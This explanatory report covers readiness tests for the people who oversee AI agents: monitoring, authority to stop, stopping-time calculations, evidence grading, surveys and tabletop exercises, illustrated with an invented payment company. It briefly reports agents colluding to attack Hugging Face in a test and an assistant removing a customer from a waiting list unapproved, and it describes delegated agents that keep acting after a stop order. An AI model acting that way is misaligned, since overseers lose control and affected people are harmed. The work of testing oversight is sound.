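# Readiness tests for the people who oversee AI agents: checking monitoring, intervention and accountability before an incident

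## What a readiness test checks

A readiness test for AI oversight checks, before an incident, whether the people assigned to oversee an organisation's AI agents could monitor them, approve or stop their actions, and answer for the results. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it take actions such as paying an invoice or changing a record. Organisations that use agents usually name someone to oversee them, sometimes because the law requires it, but this doesn't ensure that the person would notice a problem, have the access to stop it, or act soon enough. Readiness tests gather evidence on these points through methods ranging from written questions to live drills in which staff shut the agents down.

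The harness is the software that connects a model to files, accounts and tools, and it determines which actions the model can take. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists what a working harness may contain, including memory, credential handling, rate and cost limits, approval gates, monitoring and recovery procedures. Most of what an overseer relies on is therefore in the harness. A stop order that reaches only the model achieves little if the harness still lets the model use its tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes this point about agents in critical infrastructure.

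Zhu and Cai write the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the person or institution that delegates authority. They deliberately exclude from U the staff who approve actions or take over from an agent, because they do so on the delegator's behalf, and the people whom the actions affect, because they may have delegated nothing. A test result therefore applies to only one configuration. If the company changes the model or gives the harness a new tool, it has a different system and the old result may no longer hold.

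In an invented example, a company's agents read suppliers' invoices, match them with orders and release 6 payments a minute, each of 2,000 euros. The company has set a loss limit of 60,000 euros, the most it has decided it can bear to lose before someone stops the agents.

### Why overseeing actions differs from checking answers

An agent's action takes effect whether or not anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's user can read an answer and discard it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) also distinguishes agents from systems that only give advice. It says people set the goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent then acts over time, in some cases creating subagents for parts of the work.

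The most obvious difficulty is speed. At 6 payments a minute, an approver at the example company would have ten seconds for each payment, with no break all day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it oversight saturation when agents produce more output than people can review. This can start long before an error gets through, so an organisation may have no sign of it until something goes wrong, which is a good part of the reason to test early.

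The steps of a task also depend on each other. An agent that misreads an invoice at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still pay the wrong supplier. In a position paper that draws on other people's studies, Mitchell and colleagues describe how a wrong report about a tool's output can spread through a plan of many steps, and they conclude that a review of final outputs alone will miss errors. The difficulty of checking an agent varies with the work. Zhu and Cai note that a narrow coding agent whose changes are tested and recorded may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that clicks through an account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

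Agents may also delegate work to a process that continues after they have stopped. The payment agent, for example, could pass a batch of approved invoices to a separate service that sends them to the bank over the next half hour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists the interaction of agents and subagents as one reason real-time oversight is hard in practice. Agents can also work together without being instructed to, as agents in an OpenAI test did in July 2026 when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

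Finally, some actions cannot be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described a small case from Australia in which an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. *Regulating AI Agents* doubts for similar reasons that kill switches and rollbacks (restoring a system to an earlier state) will always be effective. A late reviewer can repair the damage only if the action is reversible, so the speed of oversight matters as much as its quality.

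### Who oversees, and what each person needs

Organisations give the people who oversee AI agents different titles. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, calls for a deployment owner who remains accountable for outcomes, an on-call operations owner who supervises the live agent, a risk owner who approves the authority it receives, and supervisors who check consequential actions. Whatever the titles, oversight involves five duties, and each requires different knowledge, abilities and permissions.

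| Oversight role | Must know | Must be able to | Must have permission to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver of single actions | What a correct action looks like, what the agent has done so far and what it plans next | Check the proposal against a source other than the agent's own account, in the time available | Refuse or hold the action |
| Supervisor of running agents | What normal activity looks like, and whom to call | Read alerts and logs, and tell a fault from ordinary variation | Pause an agent and raise the alarm at any hour |
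| Person who can order a stop | The loss limit, and which work will halt if the agents do | Decide on incomplete information and get the order carried out | Stop all agents and withdraw their access without asking first |
| Business owner | What the agents are for and how much authority they hold | Explain the results and put them right | Narrow the agents' authority or end their use |
| Independent checker | The plan, the rules that apply and how the records come about | Test the people in the other roles without relying on their word | See all records and report past the business owner |

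Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver has to judge each request as an expert in the task would, while keeping in mind the agent's goal, current state and earlier actions. They add that present interfaces do little to support this.

One person may hold several of these roles, except that of independent checker, because people are unreliable judges of their own work. In a small firm, the supervisor may also be the one who orders a stop. Having too many overseers can also cause problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examines a hiring system with two designated overseers and identifies a risk that neither would act because they shared responsibility. The World Economic Forum adds that the operations owner and the risk owner may disagree, and that the organisation should decide beforehand how to resolve such disagreements. The example company would need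 to decide whether the head of purchasing can overrule a stop because suppliers are waiting to be paid.

### The conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues give the fullest account of the conditions overseers need to succeed. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe the work as a loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor again to see what the intervention did.

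Monitoring works only if the relevant signs are available in time and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. A test can show which of these conditions failed, and each failure needs a different fix. If testers slip a duplicate invoice into a practice run at the payment company and nobody reacts, they can check the logs to see whether the system displayed any sign of it. If it did, they then need to find out whether the supervisor overlooked the sign or saw it and thought it harmless.

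Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for intervention: the overseer must be capable, and the intervention must be feasible. Capability consists of authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation, and coordination with others.

Authority here means having the access and permissions to act, and it is the easiest part to observe. The tester asks the supervisor on duty to suspend a practice agent, using the account they would use at night, and the system either accepts or refuses the command. Skill means knowing how to carry out the intervention. A tester can observe it by presenting a case with a known right answer and watching whether the person takes the correct steps without help. The result becomes less reliable over time because people who leave work to automation lose practice at it, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

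A person's willingness to stop an agent depends on how much risk they tolerate and how responsible they feel. Asking them about it reveals little, because few people would admit that they might hesitate. A test can instead give participants a reason to hesitate, for instance by having a manager object that a supplier will halt deliveries, and record whether they order the stop and how long they take. Even then, participants probably do better than they would in a real incident, because they know they will not lose their jobs over an exercise.

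To check a supervisor's awareness, the tester can pause an exercise halfway through, ask what the agents are doing, and compare the answer with the logs. To check coordination, the tester looks at handovers and notes when one person passed on a warning, when the next person started dealing with it, and whether two people each believed the other had acted.

An intervention is feasible if it is available, fits the situation and reduces the risk at hand. A capable supervisor may press a button that suspends the agent but leaves payments queued at the bank. Feasibility also depends on how much effort the intervention takes and what else it disrupts. If stopping the payment agents also halts payroll, the company will be reluctant to stop them. Testers carry out the intervention and observe its effect on the payments themselves.

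Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on paper in four fields: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped their teams find unclear duties and hidden dependencies. They did not measure whether organisations that meet the conditions suffer less harm, and they concede that the real-time oversight they focus on may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents. The conditions are best read as a list of ways oversight can fail. An overseer who lacks any one of them may be responsible for harm without having the means to prevent it, in which case the organisation wrongly believes it has control.

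### A good plan and a working one

Auditors have long distinguished between a control's design and its operation, which discussions of AI oversight tend to conflate. A control is any procedure that prevents or detects errors, such as a rule that a second person must sign large payments. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, auditors first test whether the control would prevent or detect the errors that matter if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. They then test whether people do operate it as designed and have that authority and competence.

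Suppose the payment company's plan states that the supervisor on duty will suspend the agents' access to the bank. If the supervisor does this correctly but payments continue because a separate service already holds the queue, the design is faulty, and training won't fix it. If suspension would work but the supervisor on Sunday nights has no login, the fault is in the operation. The World Economic Forum's playbook makes a similar distinction for agents. It treats controls as in a "design state" until engineers have built them into the live system, staff have tested the means of intervention, and nobody can bypass them in normal operation.

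The audit standard also ranks kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. An emergency stop may never have happened, so there may be no records to inspect, as there are for a payment approval that happens thousands of times. The only strong evidence then comes from performing a stop.

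The standard requires less evidence to conclude that a control fails than to conclude that it works. One failed drill at the payment company would therefore count for more than one successful drill, although the standard allows that an effective control may sometimes deviate from its design.

### Stopping time and the loss limit

The conditions so far can each be met while the whole is still too slow. What ties them together is stopping time, the time from the first harmful action until the last related process has in fact stopped. It is the sum of five parts:

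stopping time = time to detect + time to assess + time to decide + time to stop + time to confirm

The first four parts follow the loop of Gaube and colleagues. Confirmation is a separate part because an order may be acknowledged but not carried out. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* illustrates this with a hypothetical military logistics system. An operator suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The organisation cannot know that the harm has ended until someone has checked a record that does not depend on the agents.

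Each part begins at the moment the previous one ends. An alert that waits unread, or a call that nobody answers, therefore counts towards the total. The requirement on the plan is then a simple inequality:

harmful actions per minute × loss per action × stopping time ≤ loss limit

For the payment company, the left side grows by 6 × 2,000 = 12,000 euros a minute. The loss limit is 60,000 euros, so stopping can take at most 60,000 / 12,000 = 5 minutes. The company's plan allots one minute to each step.

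| Step | Ends when | Planned time | Payments released so far | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | An alert about the wrong payments reaches the supervisor | 1 minute | 6 | 12,000 euros |
| Assess | The supervisor has established that the payments are wrong and still going out | 1 minute | 12 | 24,000 euros |
| Decide | The person with authority orders a stop | 1 minute | 18 | 36,000 euros |
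| Stop | Staff have carried out the order and withdrawn the agents' access | 1 minute | 24 | 48,000 euros |
| Confirm | The bank's records show that no related process is still paying | 1 minute | 30 | 60,000 euros |

The calculation cautiously assumes that every payment after the first wrong one is also wrong, and that the company recovers none of the money. It also counts the minute of confirmation at the full rate, since a forgotten process might still be making payments. A less cautious assumption is that the rate stays at 6 payments a minute, which holds only if the harness enforces it. The World Economic Forum recommends spending caps and rate limits for agents. Under the inequality, halving the rate would give an overseer twice as much time.

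On paper, the company meets its limit exactly, but the times in the table are planned, and the company has not yet timed any of the five steps. It can time detection in a monitoring test, a sound assessment in a test of reviewers, the decision in a discussion exercise, and the stop and its confirmation in a live drill. Because the plan leaves no margin, a ten-second delay at any step would release a thirty-first payment and bring the loss to 62,000 euros.

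## Diagnostic questions and what self-reports can show

The easiest readiness test is to ask the people in oversight roles what they would do. Several organisations publish question sets for this purpose. SANS, a security training company, wrote nine questions after AI agents attacked a company in July 2026. Alerts fired in that incident, but at the wrong severity and over a weekend, and nobody on call received a page. So the first question is whether anyone would get a page within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

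Four of the nine SANS questions involve a time. One asks staff to pick a service account (an account that a program uses) at random, explain what it has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach, and time how long this takes them. This makes the question a small test, because staff who can't find the right log will discover that as they try to answer. Another asks how long the team would need to replace every credential, and when it last actually did so. A team could answer the other five questions with a plain yes, including the one on whether its response plan covers an incident at a vendor. SANS describes the set as "a directional self-check, not an audit", and it sells courses for the gaps that the questions reveal.

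Other sets of questions are for managers. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026) has seven questions to ask before deploying an agent and three for executives. *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have* (Norton, 2026), by the head of security at Australia's corporate regulator, concentrates on who can intervene. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) draws on his work leading Amazon Web Services' incident response team. DataRobot's *The first 30 days of agentic AI governance* is a typical vendor checklist. The questions fall into six groups.

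| Subject | Questions in use | What would support an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Can you list every agent now? (Baylor University) Which AI tools have you approved? (Norton) | A list of active accounts from the systems that the agents use |
| Permissions | What is the boundary on your agents' privileges, and does it constrain them? (SANS) Does an agent inherit everything its owner can see? (Baylor University) | A forbidden action that the harness refused |
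| Monitoring | Would anyone get a page at 2 a.m. on a Saturday? (SANS) Can you trace every agent's actions over the last 24 hours? (Baylor University) | The time of an alert and the time of the reply |
| Authority to stop | Who can intervene right now? (DataRobot) Who may accept the business cost of doing so? (Saul) | A named person and the record of their last stop |
| Recovery | How long would it take to replace every credential? (SANS) | The date and duration of the last replacement |
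| Responsibility | Is there a named person accountable for the agent? (Baylor University) Could you explain an incident to regulators? (Norton) | An explanation of one real action, with records |

The question sets cover recovery least thoroughly. They include questions about replacing credentials and restoring systems, but none about how much of the lost money or data the organisation would get back.

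### Observability and controllability

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) organises the subject around two criteria. Observability is how well staff can follow, in real time, an AI system's state, the basis of its decisions and its flow of data. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its actions. The institute ties observability to detecting and analysing incidents, and controllability to containing them and recovering from them. The two criteria produce four situations, which the table applies to the invented payment company.

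| | Staff can control the agents | Staff cannot control the agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe the agents** | Ideal: the supervisor sees which agent is paying wrong invoices and suspends it | Limited control: the supervisor watches the payments go out but has no means of stopping them |
| **Staff cannot observe the agents** | Limited observation: the supervisor can't tell which agent is at fault and stops them all | Unmanaged: wrong payments continue until a supplier or the bank calls |

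The institute expects organisations to have particular trouble observing agents. An agent spreads its decisions over plans, tool calls and stored memory, so staff struggle to tell which step went wrong or which part they can safely isolate. They then tend to shut everything down, although the institute would prefer them to isolate the smallest possible part and keep the rest running.

That preference can conflict with the need to stop quickly. The payment company loses 12,000 euros for every minute it spends looking for the faulty agent. A supervisor with five minutes may do better to stop all the agents before investigating, provided the company already knows what a full stop would break. Saul warns that customers who improvise can do more damage than the attacker, for example when killing an agent corrupts the data of systems that depend on it. He recommends that customers work out the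 options and their cost to the business beforehand.

The framework is conceptual, sets no thresholds and illustrates its benefits with imagined scenarios. The institute sets a demanding standard by defining a response posture as a state in which the necessary functions are actually operating. But the book ends with five yes-or-no questions that ask chief AI officers whether they understand the risks, recognise the need for monitoring and have envisioned a posture. Officers who answer "no" are directed to the relevant chapter. An officer could truthfully answer "yes" to all five questions even if the company had no way to stop an agent.

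The two criteria are more useful as measurements. For observability, a tester can time how long the supervisor takes after an alert to name the agent and the invoice concerned. For controllability, the tester can time how long it then takes for that agent's payments to stop.

### Making a question testable

"Who can stop this agent at 3 a.m. on Sunday, with which credential, and when did they last do it?" is a better question than "Do you have a stop procedure?", because anyone who has seen the written procedure can say yes to the second. Specifying the hour rules out arrangements that depend on people being in the office. The tester can phone the person named, look up the credential in the system's access list, and check the logs for the last stop, which will have left an entry if it happened.

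Answers often change when the question becomes narrower. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, with comments from an executive of the security vendor Illumio. In the survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The narrower question also sets a higher standard, so wording alone doesn't explain the difference. Still, at least a third of respondents claimed visibility but did not claim they could see and audit every action.

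Each question should also cover only one thing. The self-assessment in the *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), from the audit and advisory firm Grant Thornton, asks executives in a single question whether they have a tested response plan and the ability to trace what went wrong. A company with a tested plan but poor logs cannot answer accurately. Testers should split such questions and put each part to several people individually. If the answers conflict, the tester has found a problem that the written plan may not show.

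### Grading the answers

Testers can grade each answer by the evidence behind it.

| Grade | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | Someone says so | Whether it is true, and whether colleagues agree |
| Documented | A plan, policy, contract or manual provides for it | Whether people can do it and the systems behave as described |
| Demonstrated | Staff did it in front of a tester on a recorded date | Whether they could do it unprepared |
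| Demonstrated without warning | Staff did it without knowing that a test was coming | Whether they could do it in conditions that the test left out |

The first three grades roughly follow the audit standard's ranking of evidence, from inquiry up to re-performance. The fourth also requires the drill to be unannounced, because people who know the date can check their login the day before and stay near the phone.

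The grade describes the evidence, not the performance. If staff take forty minutes to stop the agents while a tester watches, the answer is graded "demonstrated" even though the company missed its five-minute limit. An answer with several parts takes the grade of its weakest part. Because a test result applies only to the configuration tested, a "demonstrated" answer may go back to "documented" when the agents get a new tool.

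### Ten questions for the payment company

The answers below are invented, like the company.

| | Question | Answer | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which agents and services can release a payment now? | Those in the register | A register that nobody has compared with the bank's list of active credentials | Documented |
| 2 | How fast can the agents pay? | 6 payments a minute | An engineer tried a faster rate in a test account and the harness refused | Demonstrated |
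| 3 | Can an agent change a supplier's bank details? | No | A policy forbids it, but nobody has tried | Documented |
| 4 | Who receives an alert about payments, and how soon? | The supervisor on duty, within a minute | An auditor sent a false alert unannounced on a Tuesday afternoon, and the supervisor replied after 40 seconds | Demonstrated without warning |
| 5 | What did one agent, picked at random, do in the last 24 hours? | A complete list, after 12 minutes | A tester timed the search | Demonstrated |
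| 6 | Who can order a stop at 3 a.m. on Sunday without asking first? | The supervisor names the head of finance, who names the supervisor | Two interviews | Asserted |
| 7 | With which credential would they carry it out, and when did they last use it? | An emergency account, never | The plan names the account | Documented |
| 8 | Which payments continue after a stop? | None | The manual of the service that sends payments to the bank describes a stop function | Documented |
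| 9 | How much of the money could the company recover? | Most of it | A manager remembers an earlier case | Asserted |
| 10 | Who answers to the board for the payments, and who stands in for them? | The head of purchasing and a deputy | A policy names both | Documented |

Seven of the company's ten answers rest on documents or on someone's word. A yes-or-no questionnaire would not have shown this, because the company could have claimed every item on the list, including a register, a rate limit, an alert and a stop procedure. The problem is worst in questions 6 to 8, which cover deciding to stop the agent, stopping it and confirming that it has stopped. These steps take up three of the plan's five minutes, and the company has no evidence that staff could do any of them in time.

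The better grades have limits too. The false alert in question 4 tested only whether a message reaches the supervisor on a weekday afternoon, not whether the monitoring would notice a wrong payment or what happens on a Sunday night. The 12 minutes in question 5 are well established but far too long, since the agents would pay out 144,000 euros in that time. The supervisor will have to judge the situation from the alert, so it needs to contain enough information for that.

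The company can improve some answers with little effort by comparing its register with the bank's list, logging in once with the emergency account, and trying to change a supplier's details in a test account. In a tabletop exercise, the supervisor and the head of finance would have to settle who orders the stop. Question 8 needs a live drill. For question 10, a tester could pick one past payment and ask staff to trace from the records who is accountable for it.

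### How many organisations have tested their arrangements

Surveys suggest that most organisations would get similar grades. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% did not know whether they had a documented process.

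The poll also asked how quickly the organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. In advance results from March, ISACA (2026) reported that 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% thought they would need longer. ISACA (2026) also polled 681 European respondents from 6 to 22 February, of whom 59% did not know and 21% said half an hour or less. An answer of "within 60 minutes" would be of little use to the payment company, which would lose 720,000 euros in an hour, twelve times its limit.

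The 56% is a share of people, so it doesn't show that 56% of organisations are unable to stop their systems quickly. An auditor may not know the answer even when the operations team does. Still, if people whose job is to check such controls don't know the answer, that suggests few of them have seen a test.

Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders in the United States between 23 February and 18 March 2026, and 20% said they had a tested AI incident response plan. Another 48% said they had a documented but untested plan, 29% said they were developing one and 3% said they had none, according to the Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*.

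The 20% describes Grant Thornton's sample rather than American business as a whole, because the survey took 100 respondents from each of nine industries and 50 from banking, whatever the size of the industry, and only about a quarter of respondents worked in IT. The lowest figure came from manufacturing, where Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights 2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 7%, or about seven people, had a tested plan. The 20% doesn't contradict ISACA's 12%, because ISACA surveyed a different group and asked about regular tests of a shutdown process, which is narrower than having an incident plan that someone has tested at least once.

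Security vendors paid for most of the other surveys. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 leaders for the vendor Cequence, and its question was better than most because the answers covered both time and method. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 32.2% said they could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means. Nearly 55% needed hours and manual steps, 8% would find out at a scheduled review and 4% only after measurable harm, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. A similar-sounding question in a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by the vendor Salt Security produced a much lower figure than EMA's 32.2%. Only 17.5% said they could automatically stop an agent that misbehaves in production, ITPro's *AI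 agents have a mind of their own* reported in October 2026.

The longest times come from the vendor Trellix's survey of 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reported in October that they estimated about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Most respondents count AI agents as insiders, but employees and other trusted users caused most of the incidents, so the fifteen-hour total mainly reflects incidents caused by people. At the payment company's rate, fifteen hours would cost 10.8 million euros.

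### What self-reports can and cannot show

Self-reports are good at revealing gaps that people already know about. Respondents gain little by inventing a weakness in their own organisation, so an admission is more credible than a claim of success. In the survey that Illumio commented on, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. An organisation whose own staff say the same can start fixing the problem without running a drill first.

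Self-reports can't show how people and systems would perform. When respondents say they have tested a plan, the reader can't verify it, and "tested" could mean an hour's discussion or stopping a live agent at night. Respondents can also be confident despite gaps in what they know. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* (2026) reports on a survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which the vendor Token Security commissioned in January 2026. In it, 68% were confident that they could see their agents, but 82% had found agents they did not know about. If both figures cover all respondents, at least half of them belonged to both groups. Some may have become confident because they had searched and found the missing agents, but finding one unknown agent doesn't prove that there are no more.

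A much-quoted survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, shows a similar pattern. Nine in ten IT leaders surveyed said they could find rogue agents, while 26% expected to know within minutes what impact those agents had had. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports these figures without the sample size or question wording, so the article is weak evidence for either number.

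Self-scoring encourages favourable answers because nobody asks for proof and vague words let respondents choose the most flattering meaning. The person who fills in the form is also often accountable for the result. In Trellix's survey, 69% of security chiefs worried about their own liability, and a low score would be written evidence that they knew of a gap. SANS removes part of this pressure by keeping the answers in the user's browser, but this also means that nobody checks them. In a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by the vendor Rubrik, 23% claimed full visibility of their agents. Rubrik's own report describes even this figure as a likely overestimate, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*.

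A summary of survey results can also misreport confidence as performance. Grant Thornton asked leaders how confident they were of passing an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Among those whose organisations had fully integrated AI, 74% were very confident, compared with 7% of those still running pilots. Grant Thornton then tells readers that organisations with fully integrated AI are ten times more likely to pass such an audit, but it did not audit any of them as part of the survey. Leaders who have committed their organisation to AI may be more inclined to believe that they govern it well.

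Sponsors have the opposite incentive, because an alarming result helps them sell a remedy. Grant Thornton sells advice, and the vendors sell security or monitoring products. ISACA is the most disinterested of them, but it offers courses and credentials in AI auditing, security and risk. We can't assume that the two biases cancel out, because nobody knows the size of either.

An organisation can reduce the first bias in its own questionnaires by having an independent checker grade the answers and requiring a record for any grade above "asserted". It should also accept "I don't know" without penalty, because people who expect to be blamed for that answer will guess.

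## Tabletop exercises that rehearse the decision to intervene

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their response to an invented incident as they receive new information. It requires little more than a meeting, and unlike a questionnaire, it makes people answer in front of the colleagues they would depend on in an incident. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, a study of the response to a terrorist attack, distinguishes these discussions from operation-based exercises, in which people carry out the response, and cites advice to hold the discussion first.

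Tabletop exercises suit the decision to intervene better than the other four steps that make up stopping time. Deciding needs no tools, but people who have every means of stopping often carry on. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the law and governance of halting AI agents, gives an example from aviation. Pilots whose approach to a runway is unstable must break off the landing and try again. They have the controls to do this, but only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way. A pilot who has landed safely from several unstable approaches may have learned that carrying on works, and a supervisor who has sat through many false alarms could learn the same about AI agents.

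### How to build an exercise

The organisers begin with an objective. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, a wargaming director at the consultancy Booz Allen says he asks every client why they want an exercise. Hurley also quotes a security researcher, who warns that people who hold one because it sounds like a good idea end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". The invented payment company could test whether someone orders a stop within one minute of establishing that payments are wrong and still going out. It should write down this one-minute pass mark before the exercise so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

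The players should be the people who would respond to a real incident, each in their own job. If a deputy covers Sunday nights, the deputy should play. Published role tables are a useful starting point, but they can hide a delay. In a sample table in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team is "consulted". A company that adopts this table needs to know whether the commander must wait to reach a lawyer before acting. Players will face that question quickly in an exercise set at 3 a.m.

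The scenario has to be plausible for the organisation's own agents. Companies can start from a template such as the *Situation Manual* (2024) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but cybersecurity scenarios usually involve an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) summarises an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, which found no attacker in 95% of them. The sample predates today's agents, so the share may have changed, but at least some scenarios should have an agent go wrong without an attacker.

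The facilitator reads out the scenario, plays any outsiders and releases new pieces of information, called injects, at set times. A good inject forces a choice or removes something the players were relying on. A white paper that Hurley cites recommends including tool failures and time limits, and a consultant in Hurley's article mentions a chief information officer stuck in an elevator. SANS asks whether a team has ever run a tabletop with two or more serious incidents at once, which is a sensible variation once the team can handle one.

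A separate observer keeps the log, because the facilitator is too busy to do it well. The observer notes the time of every inject, question, call and decision, who made it and the reason they gave. With three players, a stopwatch and a sheet of paper are enough. Software can also do part of the logging. Vykopal, Čeleda and Horák (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, describe a web platform that releases information automatically and collects data for assessing students. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) uses the same platform for sessions of about 90 minutes, and notes that paper-based exercises required laborious manual assessment.

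Afterwards, the organisers write up what went wrong, who will fix it and by when. They also set a date to repeat the exercise, so they can check whether the changes to the plan work.

### Exercises on record

The US government held its first AI tabletop exercise with private companies in June 2024. CISA brought together more than 50 experts from government agencies and companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, for four hours. They practised sharing information and coordinating their response to a cybersecurity incident in an AI-enabled system. A second exercise tested a draft playbook for such incidents with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA said it would incorporate lessons from both exercises into the playbook but did not name any specific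 changes.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, designed a 60-minute role-play that is closer to the decision an overseer faces. A data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake-detection tool while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The players must decide what to do about a system they no longer trust but still need. In-Q-Tel's 2024 guidebook recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because it can take weeks to find the cause of a failure and someone has to decide what the system does in the meantime. Brennen gives no figures on whether the role-play improved anyone's decisions.

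More recent exercises have dealt with agents that escape control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that the research institute RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Between 10 and 16 players acted as the US president's senior security advisers for two hours. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

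Players wanted to know who was behind the attack before choosing a response, because the right responses to China, terrorists and a rogue agent seemed mutually exclusive. They also looked for steps that would be worthwhile whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. In every run, they doubted that the government could carry out a wide-scale shutdown, and they asked which systems it could switch off individually. They said the United States had no detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

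A company can apply the same idea on a smaller scale. The payment supervisor can stop the wrong payments without knowing whether a fault, a fraudster or a bad update caused them. If the players spend their minute looking for the cause, the facilitator can include that in the report as a finding.

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that each had 15 to 20 players, who acted as cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Nobody had agreed beforehand when such attacks would count as a national crisis, so the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had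 to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks.

This misuse scenario differs from an agent failing, but the missing threshold is a problem in both. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that developers set escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

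Some exercises with similar names had other purposes. In the April 2026 exercise described in the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 14 executives discussed how to use agents to defend networks, not what to do when agents fail. Another report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series covers seven games about AI-related unrest, in which players struggled to make decisions quickly enough to be useful. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams also discuss and work through a range of scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (October 2026), but the article gives no results.

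The four runs of RAND's tabletop exercise on rogue agents gathered ideas for policy, but they are weak evidence about whether any particular team is ready. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former government officials. The scenario also jumped forward by a week between its two halves, so the runs couldn't show how many minutes a decision takes. A company that wants to know how its own staff would decide has to run its own exercise in real time.

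### An exercise for the payment company

The invented company sets its exercise at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The players are the supervisor on duty, the head of finance and the head of purchasing. They sit in separate rooms, because people around one table would notice at once that nobody had given an order. They may use only the phones and messaging accounts they would have at that hour. An auditor observes.

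The clock counts from the first wrong payment. The exercise takes the planned minute for detection as given and begins with the alert.

| Clock | New information | Who receives it | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | An odd alert: one agent has paid the same supplier three times in a minute | Supervisor | What the supervisor checks first, and when they conclude that payments are wrong and still going out |
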